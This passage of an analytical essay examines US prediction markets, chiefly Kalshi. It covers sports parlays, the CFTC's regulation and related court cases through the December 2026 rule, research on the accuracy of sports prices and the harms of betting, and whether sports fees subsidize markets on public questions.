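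Parlays also make it hard to tell what people are betting on. On the Sunday of that weekend, ordinary football contracts were about 17% of Kalshi's volume. But ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume* (2026) puts contracts related to professional football at 59% of trading across prediction markets that day. The difference presumably comes mostly from parlays with at least one football leg.

Buying a parlay is more like using a sportsbook than trading through an order book. A customer chooses the legs and asks for a price, and a professional firm offers one and takes the other side of the bet. Kalshi has generated about 37 million combinations of legs, most of which have never traded.

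Many of the legs are bets on individual players, such as how many points a basketball player will score. That Sunday, these bets made up 12% of Kalshi's ordinary football trading but 44% of the football legs in parlays, a larger share than bets on which team would win. Kalshi doesn't offer them on college football, and a rule the CFTC approved in December may restrict some of them in professional sports.

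Other contracts now last a very short time. During the World Cup, people could bet on individual penalty kicks. Short contracts have also spread to cryptocurrency, where Webull's customers can trade hourly contracts and DeFi Rate now tracks 15-minute ones. These contracts let bettors trade and exchanges charge fees many more times a day, but they leave almost no time for anyone else to use the forecast.

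Kalshi may now apply its parlay method to other subjects. In November, it published documentation for contracts on the weather at a particular place and time, and on whether a concert will be cancelled. A customer would ask for the contract and market makers would quote a price, so someone planning an outdoor event could buy protection against rain even if nobody else wanted to bet on it.

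## Does United States law ask whether a contract informs anyone?

States have long regulated gambling under their general power to protect public health and morals. Congress mostly left the matter to them, but a 1992 law stopped most states from legalizing sports betting until the Supreme Court struck it down in 2018. Each state now decides whether to allow sports betting, who may offer it and how to tax it.

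Futures contracts, which fix a price today for something delivered later, once faced a similar suspicion. Most traders close their positions without taking delivery, so their trades look a lot like bets on the price. In *Board of Trade v. Christie* (1905), the Supreme Court refused to treat Chicago's grain trading as mere gambling. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes called competent speculation "the self-adjustment of society to the probable," which is close to the modern case for prediction markets.

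According to the CFTC's proposed rule of June 2026, Congress created the agency in 1974 because it had concluded that a patchwork of state rules was damaging national commodity markets. The agency enforces the Commodity Exchange Act, which describes derivatives as serving a national public interest by "managing and assuming price risks, discovering prices, or disseminating pricing information." A farmer can sell wheat futures to lock in a price, and a baker who never trades can consult the same price before deciding what to charge. Prediction markets are meant to inform people who don't trade, as the futures price informs the baker. The Act cites this kind of benefit as a reason to regulate the markets federally, but does not require each contract to provide it.

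### From economic purpose to forbidden subjects

For about 25 years, until 2000, an exchange that wanted to list a new contract had to show that businesses could be expected to use it more than occasionally, either for hedging or as a basis for their own prices. This became known as the economic purpose test. The CFTC approved a contract only if it was not contrary to the public interest, a requirement the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* describes. A contract on frost in Florida might have passed the test, because juice companies lose money when oranges freeze.

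This test required a contract to be useful to business, which is a narrower standard than informing the public. A contract that gave an accurate forecast and helped voters choose between candidates would have failed the test unless some company also needed the contract.

Congress repealed the requirement in 2000 and let exchanges certify their own contracts. Many early event contracts had an obvious commercial use anyway. According to a CFTC notice reprinted in the *2026 Membership Book* (2026), a collection of legal documents, exchanges listed contracts on insured losses, bankruptcies and temperatures between 1992 and 2008.

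In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress extended the CFTC's authority to swaps, a broad class of derivatives that can include event contracts. It also added what is now known as the special rule, which lets the CFTC bar an event contract as contrary to the public interest if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, activity that is illegal under state or federal law, or a similar activity. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who led work on this part of the law, said that contracts on events such as the Super Bowl and the Kentucky Derby "would not serve any real commercial purpose."

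Even useful contracts could be banned. The same law banned futures on films' box-office receipts, which the CFTC had just approved. Cinemas and investors could have used the prices, but Hollywood studios had lobbied against the contracts. Onions are the only other commodity the Act excludes.

The CFTC put its new power into effect in 2011 with Rule 40.11, and the rule's wording has caused trouble since. *CFTC Proposes a Comprehensive Framework for Prediction Markets* (2026), by Milbank, a law firm that represents Kalshi, compares the rule with the statute. Congress wrote that the agency "may determine" that a contract on a listed subject is against the public interest, but the agency wrote that an exchange "shall not list" such a contract. The agency also didn't define the subjects. Another law firm, Cahill, notes that nearly every attempt to apply the rule has led to a dispute.

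A legal filing in the *2026 Membership Book* sets out two readings of the law. Under the first, the CFTC had already decided in 2011 that every contract on a listed subject was against the public interest. Under Kalshi's reading, the agency must first find that a contract involves a listed subject and then hold a separate 90-day review of whether it is harmful. Only under Kalshi's reading could the agency consider whether a contract is useful.

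The CFTC did ask whether a contract would inform anyone in 2012, when an exchange called Nadex wanted to list contracts on that year's elections. The agency brought back the economic purpose test and rejected Nadex's contracts. It reasoned that the economic effects of an election were too unpredictable for anyone to hedge with the contracts, and that no business would base its prices on them.

### The 2024 election case

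Kalshi tried again in 2023, with contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. It sued after the CFTC blocked them on the grounds that betting on an election is gaming, that many states forbid it, and that the contracts were against the public interest.

In September 2024, Judge Jia Cobb of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity. She reasoned that an election is not a game, and that a contract should be judged by the event it is about, not by the act of betting on it. Otherwise almost any event contract would count as gaming, since trading one always means staking money on an outcome. An appeals court declined to suspend the ruling, and Kalshi opened its election markets in October.

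Kalshi had argued that its prices would be useful to the public, but it won because its contracts fell outside the listed subjects. The court therefore never considered the public interest, as Mayer Brown's *The Odds Are In* (2026) points out. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025, so no higher court considered it either.

While the case was pending, the CFTC proposed to ban contracts on all the listed subjects outright. It withdrew that proposal in February 2026 under a new chairman, Michael Selig, who called it a "frolic into merit regulation." Merit regulation means officials deciding which financial products are worth having. Selig's objection would apply equally to a rule that exchanges may list only informative contracts.

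### Is a basketball game a swap?

The election ruling helped Kalshi less with sports contracts, because a basketball game is clearly a game. In the 2024 case, Kalshi had said that gaming covered contracts on events like the Super Bowl, to distinguish them from election contracts. A letter to the CFTC in the *2026 Membership Book* cites those statements to argue that sports contracts are illegal.

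Kalshi's defense of its sports contracts starts from the definition of a swap, which covers a payment that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence." For example, a hotel that expects to earn an extra $20,000 if the local team reaches the finals could buy contracts that pay out if the team is eliminated. The CFTC sides with Kalshi and has told the courts that sporting events "generate billions of dollars in economic activity."

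A contract can be a swap without informing anyone, because the definition requires only a potential consequence, and nearly every professional game has one for somebody. The hotel doesn't have to trade, or learn anything from the price that it couldn't learn from a sportsbook's odds.

The breadth of the definition is also the best argument against Kalshi's reading. If a bet on a basketball game is a swap, then apparently so is every sportsbook's bet on the same game. The Act requires swaps offered to the general public to trade on a federally licensed exchange, so state-licensed sportsbooks would have been breaking federal law for years. It seems unlikely that Congress meant to take over the regulation of sports betting in a law responding to the financial crisis.

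Judge Andrew Gordon, of the federal district court in Nevada, adopted a narrower reading in October 2025, in a case brought by the exchange Crypto.com. He distinguished between whether an event occurs and how it turns out, so a contract on whether a game will be cancelled could be a swap, but a contract on who wins could not. This reading would protect the sportsbooks, but it is hard to apply consistently. A Lakers win is the outcome of a game but could also be called an event, and an election contract is also about who wins.

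The CFTC has tried to solve the problem with an exception. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in October the agency excluded licensed sportsbooks and casinos from the definition of a swap and proposed adding event contracts to it. The exclusion took effect on October 19.

Sportsbooks no longer have to worry about Kalshi's reading of the law, but the exception makes the economic argument look weaker. A Lakers victory has the same effect on hotels whether people bet on it through Kalshi or DraftKings' sportsbook, yet only the Kalshi contract would be a swap. The CFTC's better reason for treating them differently is that traders set the prices on an exchange, though this is less true of parlays.

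### Can states still enforce their gambling laws?

Even if sports contracts are swaps, states could argue that their gambling laws also apply. The Act gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps and futures traded on licensed exchanges, and the courts disagree about how much state law this displaces.

The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit sided with Kalshi against New Jersey's gambling regulator in 2026. It reasoned that Congress had amended the Act "to do away with the patchwork of state regulations" and bring trading on licensed exchanges under the CFTC. If each state could apply its own gambling law, an exchange would again face up to 50 sets of rules for one contract. The CFTC adds that in 1974 Congress removed language that might have limited the agency's authority. One senator said this was "to assure that Federal preemption is complete," meaning federal law would override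 state law entirely.

The states reply that Congress was thinking of contracts on grain and interest rates. States have always policed gambling, and courts normally expect Congress to say so clearly when it takes over a field from the states. The special rule is awkward for both sides because, by listing gaming, Congress seems to have accepted that a contract on a game could fall under the CFTC's authority, but it also expected the agency to keep such contracts off the exchanges.

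In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for Nevada. It held that Kalshi's sports contracts are wagers and not swaps, according to Sieroty, and upheld a decision to lift the order that had shielded Kalshi from the state's regulators. The judges relied heavily on Rule 40.11, which they read as a complete ban on gaming contracts. On that reading, Kalshi was claiming federal protection for contracts that a federal rule already prohibited. The court sent the question of election contracts back to the lower court, so sports and election contracts could end up under different rules.

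In September, the Ninth Circuit also found that two tribes were likely to win their claim that sports contracts traded on tribal land violate the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act. That act is a federal law, so Kalshi can't defeat the claim just by showing that the Commodity Exchange Act overrides state law.

The disagreement between the Third and Ninth Circuits gives the Supreme Court a reason to take up the issue. By October, states, the National Football League and others were urging the Court to review sports contracts, according to ReadWrite's *Event Contracts* (2026). In early December, Kalshi was still preparing its own petition against the Nevada ruling and had asked the Ninth Circuit to delay enforcing it. By June, the CFTC was suing six states that had tried to restrict sports contracts (Front Office Sports, 2026).

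### The rule of December 4, 2026

On December 4, the CFTC approved a new version of Rule 40.11. It removes the apparent ban and requires the agency to decide whether a contract on a listed subject is against the public interest before prohibiting it. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) explains that a contract now "involves" a subject only if an event within that subject determines the payout. A contract on oil prices would not involve war merely because a war could raise them.

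Under the rule, which Kalshi lawyer William Havemann quotes in a letter to the Ninth Circuit, contracts on the "aggregated outcomes of professional or collegiate sports events" are "unlikely to be found to be contrary to the public interest," especially if the exchange monitors trading and works with the sport's governing body. The June proposal listed final scores, point differences, tournament results and players' statistics as examples of such outcomes.

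The CFTC will reject contracts on injuries, referees' decisions, fights, school sports and single actions by particular players. One player or referee can often decide these outcomes alone, which makes them easy to fix. The CFTC will also reject contracts on casino games of chance.

The CFTC applies a strong presumption against contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. It expects to find them contrary to the public interest "in the overwhelming majority of cases," according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). Elections are not on the list. RotoWire's *Trump Administration Prediction Market Proposal Leaves Sports Trading Intact* reports that the June proposal explained that elections are neither recreation nor entertainment.

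In practice, the rule would probably sort contracts like this:

| Contract | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| The Lakers win on Friday | Stays listed |
| A player scores more than 25 points in a game | Probably stays listed |
| The next pitch is a strike | Rejected |
| A quarterback is injured | Rejected |
| The US strikes Iran by June 30 | Rejected, with rare exceptions |
| The Democrats win the Senate | Not on a listed subject |
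| The Federal Reserve cuts rates in March | Not on a listed subject |

When the CFTC reviews a contract, it will now weigh the contract's value for hedging and price discovery against the risks of manipulation, misuse of confidential information and disputes over the outcome. The law therefore makes a contract's informativeness one factor in the review, but only for contracts on the listed subjects. An exchange that lists a contract on the title of a pop star's next album doesn't have to show that anyone needs the forecast.

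The CFTC has to open a review within 10 days of listing and send its written concerns by day 15. The exchange can respond by day 30 with changes or safeguards. CFTC staff may recommend a decision by day 60, the exchange can answer by day 70, and the commission has until day 90 to issue an order. If it misses that deadline, the contract can stay listed, unless the exchange has agreed to an extension.

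The default therefore favors the exchange. Before the rule was final, Shaw (2026) argued in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* that industry-friendly regulators were misapplying the Act and burdening themselves with unnecessary procedure. The timetable partly supports that complaint, since a full review of even a tenth of the contracts that exchanges certified in 2025 would mean about 160 separate cases.

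The new rule takes effect 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register, so no earlier than February 2027. Havemann argues that it makes the Ninth Circuit's reading of the old rule moot, and the judges wrote that their holding would apply until the CFTC amended that rule. But the court also held that sports contracts aren't swaps, and a new Rule 40.11 can't settle what Congress meant by "swap." Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law, so the proposal to write event contracts into the definition of "swap" may not settle the matter either.

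### Ball games and wars

The new rule makes it much easier to list a contract on a ball game than one on a war. Suppose an exchange lists one contract on a football championship and another on whether the US will strike Iran by the end of June. The CFTC has already indicated that the football contract is probably acceptable, and the exchange can reuse its terms for the next championship. The exchange would have to pay lawyers to defend the Iran contract in a review it would almost certainly lose.

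Someone who wanted useful forecasts would choose nearly the opposite. Schwarz found that demand was clearest for forecasts about wars, and he left sports out of his count.

A war contract could provide an excellent forecast and still fail the CFTC's review for other reasons. An official who knows about a planned strike could profit by betting on it, and a large enough bet could give someone a motive to cause one. Many people also share Senator Wyden's view in 2003 that betting on such events is simply wrong.

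The immediate loss of information is probably small. RotoWire notes that the limits on these subjects mostly formalize what federally regulated exchanges already did. Americans can still read the war prices on Polymarket's international exchange, which is outside the CFTC's rules. But under the rule, a regulated American exchange is unlikely to build a rival market with its own traders and professional market makers. News organizations that rely on Kalshi will also have few war forecasts to show.

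Exchanges can partly get around the limits by listing contracts on a war's consequences. A contract on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in July doesn't settle on an act of war, so it should escape the review. It could also help an airline more directly than a contract on the strike. But its price would be a poor forecast of the strike, since oil can rise for other reasons and a limited strike might barely affect it. Ceasefire contracts are a harder case because they could count as settling on the extent of a war, even though aid agencies might want the forecast and few people would object to betting on peace.

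Federal law is no longer much of an obstacle to markets on most other public questions. An exchange can certify contracts on inflation, tariffs, rents or hospital admissions without showing that they serve any purpose. If such markets remain small, it is more likely because too few people want to trade them, the reason Whitaker and Mazlish gave in 2024.

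## What is a sports price worth, and what does it cost bettors?

The price of a basketball contract can be a very accurate forecast. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (Angelini and De Angelis, 2026) studied Kalshi's prices for 1,438 professional games. Teams won about as often as their last price before the game implied. Those prices had a Brier score of 0.199 (lower is better), compared with 0.204 a day earlier. Giving every team a 50% chance would score 0.25, so even an accurate price leaves a game quite uncertain.

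Sports prices are hard to improve on. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) tested a model trained to correct Polymarket's basketball prices six hours before each game, using recent price moves, trading volume and the activity of individual accounts. Its forecasts were no more accurate than the prices, and a trading strategy based on it lost money in 2026. A model that also used injury data might have done better.

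### Prices during a game

Angelini and De Angelis also tested how quickly prices respond to what happens on the court. They built a benchmark that estimates each team's chance of winning from the score, the time left and the pregame price, without using the live price. When the benchmark rose by 10 percentage points in a minute, Kalshi's price rose by only about 6.4 points. Prices adjusted more slowly when few people were trading.

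The delay is probably smaller than this suggests. When the benchmark and the price were 10 points apart, the gap typically shrank by 4.6 points over the next five minutes. Only about 2 of those points came from the price moving toward the benchmark. The rest came from the benchmark moving back toward the price, so the benchmark had probably overshot. The two were equally accurate overall, and anyone who traded on the delay would have lost money after paying the difference between the buying and selling prices.

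In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Niusha Moshrefi examined about 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and hockey games from the spring of 2026. Prices were close to perfectly calibrated between four hours and half an hour before the end of a game. In the last ten minutes they seemed badly miscalibrated, and hockey contracts priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never paid out. Moshrefi suggests that traders on the losing side overpay for the opposite contract to limit their losses.

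A simpler explanation may be that the study counts time backward from the moment each game ended, which traders couldn't have known in advance. Suppose a hockey team is a goal down near the end, has a 15% chance of winning, and someone bets on it at 15 cents. If the team ties the score, the game goes to overtime and may last more than ten minutes longer, in which case the study doesn't count the bet as one from the last ten minutes. Many comebacks therefore drop out of the sample, and nearly all the remaining bets on trailing teams lose, even if 15 cents was the right price.

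Moshrefi compared the prices of 12,639 parlays on separate games with the prices implied by their legs, the individual bets that make up a parlay. Parlays with two to four legs typically cost what their legs implied. Those with eight legs were typically overpriced by 7%, and those with ten by 22%, though there were few of the longest parlays.

If ten teams each have a 70% chance of winning, for example, they all win about 2.8% of the time. With a 22% markup, a contract worth 2.8 cents costs about 3.4 cents, and the buyer loses 18% of the stake on average before fees. Parlays this long are common on Kalshi.

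Parlays priced at 30 cents won only about 24% of the time. This shortfall is harder to explain, because parlays at that price presumably have few legs and should have been priced fairly. Some of it may be bad luck, since the sample covers 15 days and many parlays share the same games.

### What does an exchange add to a sportsbook's odds?

Sportsbooks already published odds on nearly all of these games. Blockworks Research's *From Betting to Trading* found that Kalshi's sports prices follow sportsbook odds closely, with correlations as high as 0.996. Cotti (2026), in *Prediction Markets vs. Sportsbooks*, compared Kalshi with DraftKings on 285 professional football games. Kalshi was slightly more accurate, but chance could plausibly explain the small gap.

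An exchange price is a little easier to read than sportsbook odds. A sportsbook might ask customers to risk $110 to win $100 on either team, which implies a 52.4% chance for each. The two add up to almost 105%, so the reader has to remove the bookmaker's margin to get 50%, which takes a few seconds with a calculator.

The clearer advantages are for traders. An economist writing for Econlib (2026) lists lower fees, the chance to sell before a game ends, and no limits on customers who win. But he sees "much less value" in better forecasting how many passes a football player will catch than in better forecasting which countries will have a recession.

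### Who would act on the forecast?

A forecast is worth the improvement in the decisions it changes. Suppose a shipping firm can send a ship around an area where a storm may form. The detour costs $60,000, and being caught in the storm would cost $400,000, so the detour makes sense if the chance of a storm is above 15%. The firm knows only that storms hit the route on 10% of voyages, so it sails straight through every time, and storms cost it an average of $40,000 per voyage.

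Now suppose the firm can consult an accurate market price, which stands at 40 cents before a fifth of voyages and 2.5 cents before the rest. The firm takes the detour when the price is 40 cents, and its average cost falls to

0.2 × $60,000 + 0.8 × 0.025 × $400,000 = $12,000 + $8,000 = $20,000.

The price is worth $20,000 a voyage. As with the town's flood barriers, it would be worth nothing if the firm would make the same choices without it.

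Few people have a decision like this that depends on a basketball game. A bar might call in extra staff if the home team is likely to win, and a shop might order championship shirts. Rough odds are enough for both, and a sportsbook provides them. If the sportsbook implies 62% and the exchange 63%, the bar will call in the same number of staff. Bettors do act on small differences in the odds, but their gains come from other bettors' losses.

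Some supporters of sports contracts accept this. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, writes in *Sports dominate prediction markets* that "volume is not the same as value." It points out that a lightly traded contract on the Federal Reserve could matter far more to businesses than one on a football game.

### Three better uses for sports contracts

Some businesses can use the payout even if they don't need the forecast. In June 2026, a Manhattan bar promised free drinks if the New York Knicks won the first game of the NBA Finals. Morrow reports that the bar also bet $5,000 on the Knicks, and that the bet brought in $8,000, nearly enough to cover the drinks. If the Knicks had lost, the bar would have lost its $5,000, but its customers would have paid for their own drinks.

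The odds could also have helped the bar decide whether to make the offer. Giving away $10,000 of drinks if the team wins would cost $4,000 on average at a 40% chance of winning and $6,000 at 60%. But a sportsbook could have supplied both the odds and the bet. An exchange would be more useful to a business in a state without sportsbooks, or to one that needs to bet more than a sportsbook allows. CEI says that businesses "could potentially" hedge this way, but that doesn't show that many do.

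Unusual prices can also be a sign of match-fixing. If a team's price drops sharply without any news to explain it, someone may know that a player intends to lose. But most odd price moves will be innocent. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 games are fixed, and that suspicious trading precedes nine of those and 1% of the honest games. About 109 games would look suspicious, and only nine of them would be fixed. A league would learn which games to investigate, but betting also gives corrupt players a reason to fix games.

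The third use is research. Angelini and De Angelis call basketball contracts a useful laboratory because researchers know when each basket was scored and learn the outcome within hours. By contrast, nobody ever learns exactly what a share of stock was worth on a given day. An exchange could use sports contracts to test whether a new fee or a different kind of market maker helps prices adjust faster.

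The results may not carry over to other subjects, though. Everyone can see the score of a basketball game, whereas a market on a drug trial would be meant to draw out facts that few people know. Researchers also don't need billions of dollars of betting to run these tests, since they were running similar ones on soccer betting more than a decade ago.

### What is the enjoyment worth?

Most people who bet on a game are paying for entertainment, not trying to produce a forecast. A fair accounting should include the enjoyment they get.

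Brown, Grasley and Guido recruited 444 frequent bettors for *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?* (2025), tracked their sportsbook accounts, and asked how much money they would want in return for not betting for 30 days. The offer was real, so participants had a reason to answer honestly. The median answer was $100.

That overstates the benefit, because the bettors expected on average to break even but lost 7.5 cents of every dollar they staked. A bettor who stakes $600 a month, roughly the median in the study, therefore loses about $45 unexpectedly, which reduces the benefit from $100 to $55 a month. Using a similar calculation for each participant, Brown and colleagues found that 93% were better off with betting than without it.

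They advise particular caution about this result. Answers to such questions depend heavily on how researchers ask them, and giving up betting for a month may feel different from giving it up for good. The participants were also more educated than most weekly bettors and seemed less prone to bias. The calculation leaves out harm to others, such as a bettor's family.

### How much harm does sports betting do?

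Stanford IFDM's *Sports Betting's Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that 20% of participants thought they bet too much. On average, though, participants had small self-control problems and would have paid about 0.7 cents to bet a dollar less. Overconfidence cost them much more, and it was greatest among people who bet heavily on parlays. In the few states that publish the figures, parlays are 25–35% of the money wagered but 60–75% of sportsbooks' revenue.

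Estimates of serious addiction vary widely. The brief puts gambling disorder at 0.4% to 1% of the population. Money's *Credit Scores Fall and Bankruptcies Climb in States With Legal Sports Gambling* quotes a study in which 16% of online sports gamblers met the clinical criteria. Both figures can be right, since most people don't gamble on sports online. But Danny Funt, who wrote a book on the sports betting boom, told Morrow that in more than 25 years nobody had done a robust national study of how common gambling is.

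The best evidence of financial harm comes from states that legalized sports betting after the Supreme Court's 2018 decision. States acted at different times, so economists can compare those that had legalized betting with those that hadn't yet. *Sports Betting Across Borders* (Goss and Mangrum 2026), a New York Fed study, found that legalizing mobile betting led about 3% of people to take it up. The share of people at least 90 days late on a debt rose by 0.3 percentage points, from 10.7%. Borrowers under 40 accounted for the increase.

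If the new bettors account for all of that rise, their rate of serious late payment went up by about 10 points (0.3 divided by 0.03), roughly doubling. Liberty Street Economics' *Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (2026) highlights this figure, but it is an inference, because Goss and Mangrum had county averages for betting and debt and didn't follow individual bettors. Some of the people who fell behind may already have been betting and started to bet more.

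Another of their results is hard to reconcile with betting as the only cause of the rise in late payment. In counties just across the border from a legal state, betting rose only about 14% as much as in the legal counties, but late payment rose about two-thirds as much, by nearly 0.2 points. If late payment grew in proportion to betting, it should have risen by about 0.04 points. Something else may have been pushing it up in both places.

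*The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio, 2026) uses credit reports for about 7 million people. It finds that average credit scores fell by 0.7 points after a state legalized any sports betting, but by about 12 points when states that already had betting shops or casinos added online betting. The smaller figure is close to Goss and Mangrum's estimate of 1 point. The larger one is difficult to believe. If 3% of people took up betting, each would have to lose about 400 points, on a scale from 300 to 850, to bring the average down by 12. Even if 10% did, each would have to lose 120.

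The evidence on savings is more direct because it comes from tracking households. In *Gambling Away Stability*, Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2024) found that the money for sports betting came out of savings, not out of other gambling or spending. Households that were already short of money ran up credit card debt and overdrew their accounts more often. In a 2025 presentation, Baker and colleagues estimated that each dollar of betting reduced net investment by about a dollar. This weakens the comparison with buying a movie ticket, since betting seems to be an extra expense and not a substitute for another night out.

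### Do exchanges cause the same harm?

All of these studies are about sportsbooks. CBS News notes that the New York Fed's study didn't cover prediction markets. The study will be difficult to repeat for Kalshi because Kalshi began offering sports contracts across the country at once, leaving no group of later-starting states for comparison.

Hello Rookie's *Prediction Market Users Are Losing More Money Than Sports Bettors* describes an analysis by Citizens, an investment bank, of betting records from July 2025 to March 2026. The median prediction market user lost 8% of the money staked, a worse result than sportsbook customers had. The records came from an analytics company whose users may not be typical. A Washington Post analysis described by FlowingData found that Polymarket users, whose bets aren't all on sports, lost at about the same rate as online gamblers in Britain.

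Exchanges usually charge less than sportsbooks, but the fee is only part of what a customer can lose. Someone who pays 62 cents for a contract worth 57 cents loses 8% to the other trader, plus a fee of less than 2 cents. InGame reports that Kalshi's customers lose about 13% of their stakes on parlays, while sportsbook customers lose 18.5%. Citizens thinks prediction market users run out of money faster because they make larger parlay bets.

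It is reasonable to infer from sportsbooks that exchanges also cause debt and addiction, since the bets are similar, people place them on the same phones, and exchanges accept customers at 18. The total harm depends on how many of those customers would otherwise have used a sportsbook. A bettor who moves from DraftKings' parlays to Kalshi's may lose less, but a teenager in a state without legal sportsbooks may start betting because of Kalshi.

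### Wolfers and Hanson on whether it is worth it

Justin Wolfers, who once worked for bookmakers in Australia, still believes that markets are an efficient way to gather information. But he told Morrow that if the choice were between unregulated gambling and none, there would be "a reasonable case for shut it all down." He imagines 100 people betting on a baseball game, one or two of whom are compulsive gamblers. He asks whether it is worth letting 98 people enjoy the game a little more if two others may destroy their lives.

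Wolfers calls the math easy, but it depends on numbers he doesn't give. If each of the 98 gets $55 worth of enjoyment a month, as in the calculation above, the total is about $65,000 a year. *The Online Sports Gambling Experiment Has Failed*, a blog post by someone who enjoys sports betting, puts the social cost of a bankruptcy at around $200,000. On these figures, one extra bankruptcy every three years among the 100 bettors would cancel out the enjoyment.

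The Stanford brief reports Hollenbeck and colleagues' estimate that online betting causes about one extra bankruptcy per 10,000 at-risk adults each quarter, or four a year. If 3% of those adults are new bettors, that is more than one extra bankruptcy a year per 100 new bettors, which strongly supports Wolfers's side. But according to Michigan Public's *When legal sports betting surges, so do Americans' financial problems* (2026), the New York Fed found no significant change in bankruptcies. If the New York Fed is right, the answer depends on less extreme harms, which are harder to put a dollar value on. The $200,000 figure is also a rough guess, and casual bettors probably gain much less than $55 a month.

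In his Overcoming Bias post *Why Ban Sports Bets?*, Hanson argues that people already spend a great deal of time and money on sports, with general approval, and that betting makes games more interesting. He points out that society also lets people take large risks in choosing whom to date or in trying to become actors or musicians. Bets pay out faster than those risks, but people can gamble just as quickly in ordinary financial markets. He also says the new exchanges charge much lower fees than bookmakers did.

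Hanson responds to the worry about self-control by arguing that people could commit in advance to betting less, and that few do so given the chance. Brown and colleagues tested this by prompting bettors to consider setting limits. Many who thought they had a problem still declined, apparently because they didn't know how much they would want to bet later. So the low demand for limits is weak evidence that people don't need them. The experiment also found that self-control problems were modest on average, which supports Hanson. His argument is weaker against overconfidence, because someone who expects to break even has no reason to ask for a limit.

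The two economists therefore differ over how many bettors suffer serious harm, how bad that harm is, and how much weight to give other bettors' enjoyment. The effect of a ban also depends on how many compulsive gamblers would turn to illegal bookmakers. Better data could narrow these disagreements, but it couldn't settle how free adults should be to make expensive mistakes.

A tax would fall between Wolfers's two options. Brown and colleagues estimate that the best rate for sportsbooks is about 5 cents per dollar staked, more than twice the current average, and that it would reduce betting by around 30%. On an exchange, the same tax would also discourage traders who correct prices. It would add 2.5 cents to Kalshi's 1.75-cent fee on a 50-cent contract, so a price could be wrong by about 4 cents before anyone could profit from correcting it. An error of that size could matter for a contract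 on a recession, though it would hardly matter for one on a basketball game.

Hanson also told Morrow that he worries more about a backlash holding the industry back than about the sports betting. That is because he expects larger exchanges to attract more customers and competition over time, and he thinks many decisions could be better informed. This benefit is separate from the value of sports forecasts, and it depends on whether the growth reaches markets on other questions.

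## Has sports money improved the markets on public questions?

An exchange that lists a contract on inflation needs a license, a clearing house, staff to watch for manipulation, and firms willing to post offers. Fees from sports contracts can pay for most of this. InGame applied Kalshi's fee formula to the exchange's 2025 trades and found that takers paid $263.5 million, of which $234.6 million came from sports. Everything else, mostly elections and Federal Reserve decisions, brought in less than $30 million. Kalshi earned more than that in a single football weekend in September 2026, with fees of $18.2 million on Saturday and $17.6 million on Sunday, according to Tupikova.

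Supporters of sports contracts argue that this money subsidizes more useful markets. CEI writes that sports activity "can help sustain a market that extends well beyond sports," because a customer who comes to bet on a game finds contracts on politics and the economy in the same app. Eric Zitzewitz similarly told Morrow that the "fun" markets draw attention to those on company earnings and other financial news, and that people who rely on press coverage miss "a proliferation of really interesting markets."

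CEI cites Kalshi data showing that more than a third of customers who trade sports go on to trade something else. Quartz (2026) reports that Kalshi gained 3 million users during the World Cup, so if they behave the same way, about a million will try other contracts. But those contracts could be five-minute bets on Bitcoin, and some of these people would have joined for the elections anyway.

The subsidy may work better through professional firms. Suppose it costs a trading firm $1 million a year to connect to Kalshi, and quoting prices on economic contracts would earn it $200,000 a year after paying the staff who do it. The firm wouldn't connect for that alone, but if its profits on parlays already cover the $1 million, the economic contracts are worth adding.

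There are a few signs that sports money has improved these markets. In April 2026, an environmental hedge fund used a Kalshi contract tied to California's auction of carbon allowances, and the trading firm Jump provided the liquidity. Chernikova reports that the broker, Greenlight Commodities, had first pitched the idea to its power and gas clients, but none made even a small trial trade. Greenlight has since arranged trades of up to $7 million, but it had only about five active clients.

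Kalshi also lists contracts on when ski resorts will open. In *I Got An Email From Kalshi Asking If I Wanted To Hedge*, Gouker (2026) quotes a marketing email about a property manager in Big Sky who used one to protect his early-season bookings. An exchange probably could not survive on the fees from such contracts.

### What sports might take away

The fee figures also support the opposite argument. To earn another $29 million in 2025, Kalshi could have doubled its business outside sports or increased its sports business by about 12%. A company that wants to grow will probably assign its best engineers to sports and put sports at the top of its home page.

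Informed traders go where the noise traders are, so the money sports bettors lose also rewards research only into the games they bet on. The institutions that take the other side of parlays or exploit small traders' biases can profit without learning anything about the economy.

How much sports crowds out markets on public questions depends on which resources are limited. The trading firm in the example can hire a second team, so its work on parlays need not reduce its work on economics. But managers' time is harder to expand, and so is the amount a customer is willing to lose in a month.

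Hanson told Morrow that larger markets will also bring legal precedents, but this seems doubtful for sports. Kalshi won its election case before it offered any sports contracts, and those contracts have since provoked much of the states' opposition. In May 2026, Minnesota's legislature approved a bill that would make it a felony to host or advertise a prediction market there, according to *Is Sports Now Only 70% Of Kalshi's Volume?* *Kalshi, Utah, And The Consequences Of Playing Chicken With States* (Gouker, 2026) reports that Kalshi's founders face criminal charges in Utah. When a state shuts out a whole exchange, its residents also lose access to the exchange's contracts on elections and inflation.

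### Did trading on useful questions grow?

The best data cover the 6,797 potentially useful questions that Schwarz selected for his essay in Asterisk, most of them from January 2024 to early March 2026. He first removed whole categories, such as sports and crypto, which left 13,500 questions. He then adjusted his criteria for sorting those until he was satisfied.

| | Around the 2024 election | Early 2026 |
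|---|---|---|
| Trading per month | $534 million | $466 million |
| Average per question | $2.3 million | $1 million |
| Median per question | $81,000 | $42,000 |
| Questions per month (total ÷ average) | about 230 | about 470 |

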